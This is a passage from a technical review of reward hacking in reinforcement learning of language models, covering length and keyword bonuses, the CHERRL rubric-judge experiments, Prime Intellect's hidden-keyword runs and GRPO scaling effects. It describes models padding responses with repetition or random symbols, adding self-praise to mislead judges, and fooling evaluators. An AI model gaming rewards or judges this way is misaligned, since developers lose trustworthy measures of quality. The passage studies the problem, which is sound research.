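Accuracy among the completed responses would help separate the two explanations. If it stayed constant while overall accuracy fell, the limit would be the main cause. If it also fell, longer solutions would be worse even when the model finished them. The comparison is imperfect because the hardest problems tend to produce the longest responses, so they would drop out of the completed set first. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to unfinished responses, and the 52.9% in the repeat experiment supports this.

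### A bonus that runs out early

Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus for words that often accompany careful reasoning: "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". With A as the number of such words in a response, the reward was

correctness + min(A, 20)/20

This bonus also has a maximum of 1, but it is far easier to earn. Each of the first 20 words adds 0.05, enough to offset a loss of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. Yet this was the only one of their methods that did not noticeably hurt accuracy. It also lengthened responses, but less than the length bonus did.

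The cap probably explains much of the difference. Twenty words take up little space, and once the model reaches the cap, it can raise its reward only by being right more often. If all eight responses in a GRPO group have reached the cap, the bonus has no influence on them. The length bonus keeps growing until the response no longer has room for an answer. Chen and colleagues chose the cap to keep the model from just producing the keywords. Steady accuracy shows that the extra words did little harm, but it doesn't prove that they reflected real checking.

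### A length reward that depends on correctness

Responses can grow to the token limit even without a length bonus. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO on 7,500 competition problems to train two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had already learned from long worked solutions. The only reward was 1 for a correct answer, so λ = 0. Responses still grew until they reached the limit of 14,336 tokens, and accuracy at times fell almost to zero. A collapse in a run with a length bonus is therefore not always due to the bonus.

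In these runs, the share of cut-off responses leveled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues explain that the length limit acts as an implicit length penalty, since a response without an answer gets no reward. Chen and colleagues' bonus would weaken this penalty if it also applied to cut-off responses.

To control length, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that follows part of a cosine curve. With x as the share of the maximum length, it is

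r₁ + ½(r₀ − r₁)(1 + cos πx)

The reward moves smoothly from r₀ for a very short response to r₁ for one just under the length limit. In the main runs, as length increased, the reward fell from 2 to 1 for right answers and rose from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response cut off at the limit earned −10. The table compares this reward with the plain sum, assuming that the sum treats cut-off responses as wrong.

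| Share of maximum length | Right, plain sum | Wrong, plain sum | Right, cosine | Wrong, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.75 | −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cut off | – | 0.00 | – | −10.00 |

The cosine reward increases with length for wrong answers and decreases with length for right ones, so it is not of the form V + λb. The aim was for the model to think longer about problems it could not yet solve and more briefly about the others.

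For a policy with accuracy p, the average reward changes with length in proportion to 10 − 11p. Longer responses therefore get a higher average reward whenever accuracy is below 91%, and the effect is stronger at lower accuracy. At 50% accuracy, going from 50% to 60% of the maximum length would raise the average reward even if accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the plain sum.

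Nevertheless, the 8-billion-parameter model trained more stably with the cosine reward than with the plain correctness reward. Its response length and training accuracy fluctuated less, and it did better on benchmarks. A likely reason is the penalty of −10 for a cut-off response, which makes reaching the length limit as bad as giving a wrong answer immediately. If so, this penalty mattered more than the rate at which the reward traded accuracy for length.

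Another version of the reward gave right answers from 0 points for the shortest to 10 for the longest, and gave wrong answers 0. Length then grew explosively, and the model became less able to stop before the length limit, which lowered its benchmark results. Going from a third of the maximum length to half of it doubles the reward for a right answer, so longer answers increase the average reward as long as accuracy stays above half its earlier level. Restricting the bonus to right answers therefore does not protect accuracy. The run combined this trade of accuracy for length, which the reward permits, with the damage from hitting the limit.

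### Repetition as a cheap way to write more

With enough training, the model also increased its cosine reward by repeating text to lengthen its responses to hard problems, without getting better at solving them. It used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

This failure can occur without a context limit or a deliberate exchange of accuracy for length. Yeo and colleagues wanted length because they expected it to come from more reasoning, but a model can produce the same length by repeating itself without reasoning. If the model almost never solves a certain problem, stretching its wrong answer from 25% to 75% of the maximum length raises the reward by about 7 points. A right answer would raise it by at least 9.5 points, but the model rarely finds one to learn from. Yeo and colleagues observed that low training accuracy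 went with stronger pressure toward length and more repetition, as one would expect from the expression 10 − 11p.

They added a penalty for repeating any sequence of 40 tokens, which subtracts 0.05 for each token in the repeated sequence. The cosine reward for a wrong answer rises by at most about 0.0011 per additional token, so copied text loses roughly 45 times as much reward as it can gain. With the penalty, responses became shorter and benchmark results improved. A model could still pad its responses by restating the same thought in different words.

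The penalty worked best when it mainly affected the tokens close to the repetition. PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it, and a discount factor reduces this credit with distance. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 50.4% of the problems on the MATH-500 test. Training raised this to 55.7% with no discount on either reward, and to 58.0% with a discount factor of 0.999 on the repetition penalty alone. When Yeo and colleagues applied a factor of 0.99 to both rewards, accuracy fell to 47.9%. With that factor, the reward for a right answer has almost no influence on steps taken 1,000 tokens earlier, and the model abandoned promising approaches too quickly.

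### Smaller length rewards in later training

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, used a similar reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. The reward for a right answer was 1 up to 25,600 tokens, then fell gradually to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. The reward for a wrong answer rose with length from −1 to −0.5, which it reached at 3,702 tokens. They also penalized repeated five-word sequences, at an eighth of the weight given to correctness.

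After 90 training steps, average accuracy on a 2025 competition for high-school students had risen from 63.1% to 78.0%, and responses across all reasoning tests were about 1.5 times as long. In training, wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones, which Abdin and colleagues attribute to their reward. But the reward did not increase with length beyond 3,702 tokens, so it cannot directly explain why responses kept growing toward the limit. A cut-off response received −0.5, the same as any long wrong answer, so continuing without a solution did not lower the reward. GRPO may also have contributed, because the version they used averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. The reward leveled off as more responses reached the limit, a milder form of the problem in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

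*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the length incentive only to wrong answers and only up to a target. For each problem, the target was the length of the original model's response plus a fixed increment. A wrong answer lost about 0.033 for every 1,000 tokens it fell short, while a right answer scored 1 at any length. At 50% accuracy, adding 1,000 tokens toward the target would raise the average reward only if accuracy fell by less than 1.7 points. With Wang and colleagues' 8,192-token limit, Chen and colleagues' bonus would have raised this threshold to 6.1 points. A separate penalty applied when any sequence of ten tokens appeared more than ten times.

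With both the length incentive and the repetition penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.4% after training on correctness alone. The tests allowed about 32,000 tokens, so responses that would have hit the training limit could still finish. The length incentive without the repetition penalty also improved accuracy, but responses became extremely long and much more repetitive. When Wang and colleagues demanded 8,000 additional tokens at once instead of a few hundred, the model could not yet produce that much useful reasoning, so it filled its responses with repetition loops and its reasoning got worse.

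Preventing repetition can lead a model to exploit the reward in another way. Wang and colleagues also tried directly rewarding the number of distinct ten-token sequences, so that copied text would earn nothing. The count rose sharply at first. Then the model began to fill its responses with random characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, which almost always form distinct sequences, and accuracy fell.

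## A judge's score plus a yes-or-no bonus for style: the CHERRL experiments

Most tasks have no answer key, so developers often ask a language model to judge each response against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based Reinforcement Learning) to study training with a judge whose bias they know. One judge gives each response a gold score V from 0 to 1 based on the rubric. A separate judge checks only whether the response has a chosen feature, and sets b to 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The reward is V + λb, with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. A response with the feature and a gold score of 0.5 therefore gets the same reward as a perfect response without it.

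A response can earn this bonus only once, while a length bonus keeps growing as the response gets longer. Because this bonus is bounded, the collapse that heavy-tailed error causes cannot occur here.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. Both judges were the same 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-27B. The training prompts came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, or from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. On each dataset, they tried four features:

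| Feature | Examples of what earned the bonus |
|---|---|
| Specific words | "Empower" and related words on VerInstruct, a "feel free" closing on HealthBench |
| Blessing phrases | Polite or reassuring words at the end |
| Self-praise | A remark that the response meets the user's needs |
| Rigid format | A three-part structure, such as exactly three sections with headings |

### How the onset of hacking is defined

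Reward curves are noisy, so Wang and colleagues use a fixed rule to identify when hacking begins instead of judging by eye. The rule uses two measurements at each training step. One is the average gap between the total reward and the gold score. The other is how often the feature appears among responses with a total reward of at least 0.99, provided there are at least 20 such responses. The rule averages both measurements over five neighboring steps.

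Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step where the gap and the feature's frequency both pass their thresholds. Any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they combine three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the frequency (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

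The gap is λ times the share of responses that earn the bonus. At λ = 0.5, the three gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses earning it. The bonus tends to be more common among top-scoring responses, because a response that earns it needs a gold score of only 0.49 to count as top-scoring, instead of 0.99.

Neither measurement requires the gold score to fall or even stop rising, so the onset marks when the feature becomes common, not necessarily when quality starts to decline.

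Because the onsets are known, researchers can also test methods for detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without the separate gold and bonus scores. Its estimate of when hacking began fell within the range in four of six runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. A simpler monitor, which checked samples from each step in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the runs. Hacking occurred in all six, so the test did not measure false alarms.

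### Results in eight settings

Six of the eight settings showed hacking. For the benchmark scores below, models trained on VerInstruct were tested on IFBench, which measures how well they follow precise instructions, and the others were tested on HealthBench. The last column gives the difference in points from a model trained on the same data without a bonus.

| Training data | Feature | Onset step | Range | Benchmark score | Difference |
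|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 | −9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | None | – | – | – |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 | −3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 | −11.3 |
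| HealthBench | Rigid format | None | – | – | – |

In the six runs with hacking, the total reward kept climbing while the gold score leveled off or fell. Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets and did the most damage.

On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. With a bonus for either specific words or blessing phrases, it still improved slightly over its starting score, as one would expect if the bonus had only diverted part of the optimization. With the self-praise bonus, it ended 6.7 points below its starting score. On IFBench, the model scored 31.7 before training and lower after training with any of the three bonuses.

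The smaller differences are uncertain. Wang and colleagues give one score per setting, without a margin of error. The IFBench scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts. If the test was that size, a 6-point drop is 18 prompts, or about 1.6 standard errors. *Checking the Checkers* lists these experiments among the field's results that rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

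### Which features the policy exploits first

To try to explain when hacking began in each run, Wang and colleagues examined the first 60 steps of training, before any run had started hacking. They counted a response as successful if its gold score was above 0.5, and calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it.

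Suppose that 50 of 1,000 successful responses contain self-praise, and 90 of 1,000 unsuccessful ones do. The odds of self-praise are 50/950, or 0.053, for the successful responses and 90/910, or 0.099, for the unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio is 0.053/0.099, or about 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses, and a ratio above 1 means it is more common in successful ones.

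| Setting | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies generally exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra training a policy needs to move away from good responses and discover a feature with a low odds ratio. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and the onset of exploitation is −0.83. If the onsets were in random order, a correlation at least this negative would occur about 3% of the time. But the runs are not all independent, because two of them reward self-praise, and those two have the only very low odds ratios.

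The theory of the best KL-penalized policy predicts an effect in this direction, because a feature's frequency follows the same covariance rule as the gold score. For a feature present in a share p of responses, the covariance with U is p(1 − p)(λ + Δ), where Δ is the average gold score of responses with the feature minus that of responses without it. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the growth rate of the feature's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

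growth of log-odds per unit of 1/τ = λ + Δ

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for a model's tendency to agree with its users. Optimization initially increases agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than others.

However, the predicted effect is too small to explain the onset times. Suppose half of the responses without a feature succeed, and success has a gold score of 1 and failure 0. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of responses with the feature succeed, so Δ is −0.15 and the log-odds grow at a rate of 0.35. With an odds ratio of 1.09, the rate is 0.52. The feature with the higher odds ratio would spread 1.5 times as fast, but on VerInstruct the policy exploited specific words about four times as early as self-praise.

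The feature's initial frequency could account for the rest. Going from 1% to 20% of responses takes four times as large an increase in log-odds as going from 10% to 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the two settings without hacking, but their comparison of the other six does not adjust for frequency. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a planted keyword's initial frequency and its effect on reward both matter.

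Rarity is a larger obstacle in training than in the formula. The best penalized policy increases the probability of every response with the feature, however rare, but a training program can reward only responses it has sampled. If a feature appears once in 100,000 responses, a run may end before the bonus has any effect. Longer training might therefore have led to hacking in the two settings that showed none.

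### A format the model rarely produced

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. With the word bonus on HealthBench, the feature's frequency rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. With the format bonus on VerInstruct, however, it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues suspected the format was hard for a small model to produce. To test this, they told the original Qwen3-4B directly to use each feature and had the bonus judge check the results. Over 300 trials, the model succeeded 100% of the time with specific words, 99% with blessing phrases, 95% with self-praise, and 66% with the format.

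This fits the slow growth, but it can't be the whole explanation. The model produces the format two times out of three when asked, so it is able to use it far more often than the 20–30% of responses at which growth was so slow. Following an explicit request is also a different task from discovering, through rewards alone, that a three-part structure earns a bonus. Such a structure has to shape the answer from the beginning and may conflict with what the user asked for, whereas a closing phrase can be added to almost any finished answer.

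### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0. The odds ratios again come from the first 60 steps.

| Setting | λ | Onset step | Step when feature reached 20% | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, specific words | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 0.79 |
| HealthBench, specific words | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, specific words | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 0.87 |
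| VerInstruct, rigid format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 0.88 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 0.95 |

At λ = 0.3 and λ = 1.0, the format had a higher odds ratio than the words, yet its onset came more than 180 steps later. These results contradict the CHERRL paper's conclusion that features with lower odds ratios were exploited later at every λ. Only the original λ = 0.5 run fits that conclusion, and it does so when the odds ratio is measured over the first 60 steps but not over the first 30, when it was 1.01 for the format and 0.78 for the words. The link between odds ratio and onset is a plausible hypothesis, but the additional runs don't support it.

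The onset steps are also hard to compare across values of λ. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, 27% to 40% of responses had to earn the bonus for onset to register at λ = 0.3, but only 8% to 12% at λ = 1.0. A larger bonus would then produce an earlier onset even if the feature spread at the same pace. This may have happened with the format, which reached 20% at almost the same step in all three runs, and 30% at step 311 or 312.

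For specific words, the larger bonus sped up the spread, but making it 3.3 times as large brought the 20% mark forward by a factor of only 1.7. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which a larger bonus also increases. Suppose a group of eight responses has gold scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one response with an average gold score earns the bonus. Its scaled reward is 1.2 at λ = 0.3, 1.7 at λ = 0.5 and 2.3 at λ = 1.0. The scaled reward cannot exceed about 2.6, however large λ becomes.

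The same scaling can contribute to the rapid spread after onset. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO adds several rewards together, the one that varies most has the most influence. With λ = 0.5, the bonus has a standard deviation of 0.07 when 2% of responses earn it and 0.25 when half of them do. In the example, the bonus would go from having much less influence than the gold score to having more.

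### Comparing the losses with the theoretical limit

With exact optimization and no KL penalty, a bonus between 0 and λ can lower the gold score by at most λ, which here is half of the judge's scale. The observed losses are 3.0 to 11.3 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 6.0 to 9.6 on IFBench, or about 0.03 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Benchmark scores are not the judge's scores, so the conversion is rough, but the losses are clearly within the limit.

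The limit is so loose that this is a weak test. A stricter limit applies if any response can be given the feature while lowering its gold score by only a small amount, δ. Adding the feature to the response with the highest gold score gives a total reward of that score, minus δ, plus λ. An exact optimizer must choose a response with at least this total. At most λ of the total can be bonus, so the chosen response's gold score is at most δ below the highest.

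Adding "feel free to ask" to a good medical answer should barely lower its gold score, so an exact optimizer would write the best answer it could and add the phrase. A KL penalty doesn't change this much if the feature is unrelated to quality, because the bonus then doesn't affect the gain in gold score at a given τ. By this stricter limit, even the 3-point loss on HealthBench is surprisingly large, if it isn't just noise.

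The self-praise results are also hard to derive from the early odds ratios alone. Under exact optimization, the gold score falls only if Var(V) + λ · Cov(V, b) is negative. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half the responses contain self-praise, the responses with self-praise would have to score at least 0.32 lower on average than the rest for the gold score to fall. The difference calculated from the odds ratio was only about 0.15.

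The bonus for specific words on VerInstruct is an even clearer case. Early in training, answers with these words were slightly better, but the model finished with a lower IFBench score than it started with. The detection agent examined the log and described the exploit as repeated phrases about empowerment. This looks like an extremal failure, in which a harmless word becomes a template that the model repeats at the expense of following instructions. The bonus gave no extra reward for repetition, so the template must have spread because it was an easy and reliable way to earn the bonus.

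Training can even leave a policy with a lower total reward than it could otherwise reach. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a weight of 0.9 on correct answers and 0.1 on negative answers, right or wrong (λ = 0.11). Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The model eventually gave negative answers almost every time, and its accuracy was 2–3%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. That loss of accuracy is more than twice what an exact optimum of the total reward allows. The total reward was about 0.12, while the model trained only on correctness would have earned about 0.28.

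Li and colleagues trace this to problems that the model rarely solves. On those problems, GRPO's scaling magnifies even a tiny bonus, as it can with a length bonus. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and only one is negative, that answer gets a scaled reward of 2.6, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. A smaller weight delayed the collapse in this model but did not prevent it. A 4-billion-parameter model, which solved more of the problems, kept nearly all of its accuracy at the same weight of 0.1.

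When Li and colleagues paid the bonus only for correct answers, the smaller model kept its accuracy too, which supports their explanation. Scaling each reward separately, as *MO-GRPO* proposes, did not help. That method gives every reward equal influence, so a small λ doesn't limit the effect of the bonus.

CHERRL's gold scores can take more than two values, so groups in which every response has the same gold score are probably less common than with right-or-wrong scores. But the scaling works the same way, and when the gold scores in a group are close together, a bonus of 0.5 largely decides which responses training reinforces. The gold score then has little influence on training for the prompts where the model has not yet learned to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

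### How far the clean judge can be called gold

Two of CHERRL's creators checked the clean judge by scoring responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wang and colleagues describe as close agreement.

The error is about as large as the biggest loss on HealthBench. If it is random, it largely averages out over many responses. But if the judge scored more leniently as a feature spread, the gold curve would understate the damage. Comparing the signed errors before and after onset would reveal such a shift, which an average that ignores direction can't show.

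Because both judges use the same model, differences between V and b do not come from differences between models. However, the clean judge may share the preferences of the model whose bias the experiment imitates. If the clean judge gives self-praising responses an extra 0.1, the true bonus for self-praise is 0.6, and the recorded gold score for those responses is 0.1 too high.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much the choice of judge matters by comparing the judges used in training with the majority vote of a reference panel on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgments, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Training with the weaker judge led to clear hacking. Training with the stronger judge reduced it, but the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this judge newly counted as met during training.

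*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three judges from different model families to avoid depending on any single one. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. It also describes an experiment in which the policy's outputs fooled both the gold judge and the judge used in training.

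Even a perfectly accurate judge would depend on its rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on 78% of prompts, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The human check in CHERRL used the same rubrics as the judge, so it could not detect this kind of problem.

The benchmarks provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the training judge. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the model trained with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits the first model learned misled the evaluator. But on IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a response follows its instructions, the same model scored 9.6 points lower than the one trained without a bonus.

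## A task score plus a hidden keyword bonus: when the policy turns to the bonus

In the CHERRL runs, policies tended to exploit a feature sooner if it already accompanied good answers, but the experimenters did not control how common each feature was at the start or how much the policy could still learn from the task. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varies both. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, published these experiments in May along with an offer of free runs for people who wanted to try their own. The company says a demonstration run costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes.

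The reward in these runs is

U = (1 − w) · task score + w · keyword

The keyword term b is 1 if the response contains a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and the prompt never mentions the bonus. Dividing the reward, (1 − w)V + wb, by 1 − w gives V + λb, with λ = w/(1 − w), and doesn't change the ranking of responses. A w of 0.1 would make λ about 0.11, and a w of 0.5 would make it 1. Prime Intellect does not report which value it used. The difficulty comparisons below are still informative because they kept the hidden incentive the same, but they can't show how large a bonus has to be before it matters.

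Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, for 100 steps of 128 responses. In most runs, the prompt asked for a short text, for example on the benefits of exercise, and a program checked constraints such as exactly five sentences, no commas, and the word "energy" at least twice. The hidden word was "silver". The runs used no judge model, so there is no doubt whether a response earned the bonus.

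### Rare words take longer

To study the effect of a word's starting frequency, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints, and rewarded a different word in each run. The word was apparently the only thing training could improve. The last two columns of the table are calculated. One gives the chance that a batch of 128 responses from the original model contains the word. The other gives the number of steps the word would take to reach 50% if its log-odds rose at the same constant rate as they did for "forgotten".

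| Word | Frequency before training | Steps to 50% of responses | Batches containing the word | Steps at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 100% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 87% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 45% | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 33% | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 18% | 29 |

The formula for the best KL-penalized policy predicts a constant rate if each training step strengthens optimization equally. This prediction fits "midnight" well but is far too optimistic for the three rarest words, probably because many early batches contained no example to reinforce. At first, "Tuesday" would have appeared in fewer than one batch in five, but by step 100 it had reached 47.7% of responses and was still climbing.

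These words differ in more than rarity. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the vocabulary. When "Tuesday" was rewarded, the model wrote different stories, in which "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The frequencies are also uncertain. All six match whole-number counts out of 640 responses. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared in a single response, and its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere between 0.004% and 0.9%.

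Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The evidence supports this down to roughly the frequency of "Tuesday". A feature that occurs once in 100,000 responses has only a 12% chance of appearing at least once in the 12,800 responses of a run like this, if its frequency stays constant. A keyword is also an unusually easy hack, because the same word works on every prompt. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing hacks on coding problems through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another.

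### When the task has nothing left to teach

For the second comparison, Prime Intellect kept the same prompt and hidden word and changed only how the checks added up to a task score.

| Task score | What happened to it | Steps until half the responses said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
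| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the task was too hard for the model, somewhat more slowly when the model had already solved it, and slowest when the model could still improve. This order may reflect a real effect, but the gaps are small compared with the probable noise. Prime Intellect reports one number per setting, and the two settings where the model could still improve differ from each other by 19 steps, more than the easy settings differ from the average of all checks. A separate run without a system message, apparently the same setup as the 58-step run, took 64 steps.

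Another run added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v". Since "silver" contains one, every response with the hidden word failed a check. Prime Intellect gives no step count, but it found that the rule still encouraged the hack. Its explanation is that the rule is hard to follow anyway, so the task score stopped improving earlier.

The rule against the letter "v" also penalizes "silver" less than it seems to. The check is pass or fail, so a text on exercise that already contains "have" or "improve" has failed it and loses nothing more by adding "silver". Even for a response with no other "v", the penalty is modest. If the rule is one of ten checks with equal weight, breaking it lowers the reward by (1 − w)/10 and the word adds w, so including "silver" raises the total reward whenever w is above about 0.09.

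A warning in the prompt also backfired. When a system message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors, "silver" took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without a message. Prime Intellect suggests that naming the topic makes the word more likely. If so, this is another effect of the starting distribution, which could be tested by counting "silver" under each prompt before training. A message that permitted the model to optimize for any scoring pattern also sped up the hack, to step 51. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the warning again sped up the hack, from step 66 to step 53, but the permission prevented it for all 100 steps. Each condition had only one run, so the permission's opposite effects on the two models may be due to chance.

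### What dividing by the standard deviation does to λ

Prime Intellect explains the effect of task difficulty as competition between the two rewards. In its account, each training step carries little information, and whichever reward can still improve takes up most of it. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a strong task signal does not weaken the keyword signal unless something rescales the total.

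Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the size of a bonus stops mattering in groups whose responses tie on the task, as in the runs by Li and colleagues. For example, eight responses might all have a task score of 0.8, with the keyword in two of them. At λ = 0.01, those two are 0.0075 above the group's mean reward and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so they get a scaled reward of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The scaled rewards are the same at λ = 0.5. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant around 10⁻⁸ would matter only for a bonus almost as small.

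Now suppose that four of the eight responses have a task score of 0.9 and four have 0.7, with one keyword in each half. The standard deviation is 0.10, nearly all of it from the task. At λ = 0.01, the keyword now raises a response's scaled reward by only 0.10, compared with 2.31 in the group of equal scores. In general, having the keyword is worth

λ / SD(U)

where SD(U) is the standard deviation within the group. If the task scores vary widely, this is close to λ/SD(V). If they are all equal, it is 1/SD(b), whatever λ may be.

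Within a single group, the division scales quality and bonus alike, so their ratio is still λ. The distortion comes from adding up groups. In a batch with equal numbers of the two kinds of group above, the keyword is worth 1.2 on average, 12 times as much as in the groups where quality varied, while the groups with equal scores add nothing in favor of quality. The effective weight therefore depends on how often responses to the same prompt tie on the task, which happens most when the task is too hard or too easy.

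The value of the keyword also changes during training. Suppose λ is 0.1, a quarter of responses contain the keyword, and the spread of task scores within a group shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 as the model masters the task. The value of the keyword then triples from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the reward function is the same.

### Whether these runs divided

This account probably doesn't apply to the difficulty results, although it fits them. By default, Prime Intellect's training software subtracts the group average from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation, according to the company's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, a documentation page from the month of the experiments, and *Algorithms*, a later page. This variant is Dr. GRPO, which, according to inclusionAI's *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*, corrects a bias in GRPO that artificially lengthens responses, especially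 wrong ones. The write-up of the keyword experiments doesn't name an algorithm, so the experimenters could have replaced the default.

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the keyword responses in the group of equal scores get an advantage of +0.0075 at λ = 0.01 and +0.375 at λ = 0.5. The bonus's effect then stays proportional to λ, as intended, and a collapse like the one Li and colleagues traced to GRPO's scaling would need another cause here.

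Other parts of the software can still rescale the signal. According to Prime Intellect, the trainer by default discards tokens with no learning signal and averages the loss over the rest. Suppose a batch has 16 groups of eight responses, every task score is tied within its group, and the keyword appears in only two groups. The other 14 groups have no signal, so the loss is averaged over 16 responses instead of 128. If the responses are of similar length, the keyword counts eight times as much as it would if task scores varied in every group and all 128 responses stayed in the average. Unlike division by the standard deviation, this keeps the signal proportional to λ.

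Adam, a common optimizer, can have a related effect because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. A weak keyword signal can therefore produce nearly full-sized updates once the task signal fades. Prime Intellect's runs don't separate these explanations, but repeating the difficulty comparison with several values of w, and with the filter on and off, would help.

### Direct reinforcement and spillover

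Having room to improve at a task doesn't always keep a policy from learning a hack, since learning the task may also teach the hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this for a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each response. The verifier accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which the paper calls hacks. In terms of a composite proxy, V is 1 for a correct response, b is 1 for a hack, and λ is 1. No response can be both, so hacks and correct responses are competing ways to earn the same reward.

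The best KL-penalized policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the ratio of hacks to correct responses would never change. Gradient training does not preserve this ratio. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, q the share of accepted responses that are hacks, and z the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)). For exact gradient steps of vanishing size, Moya and colleagues derive

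rate of change of z = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² ]

Here s_G is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct responses, which is the direction in parameter space that increases their probability fastest. The gradients s_H and s_N are defined the same way for hacks and for rejected responses.

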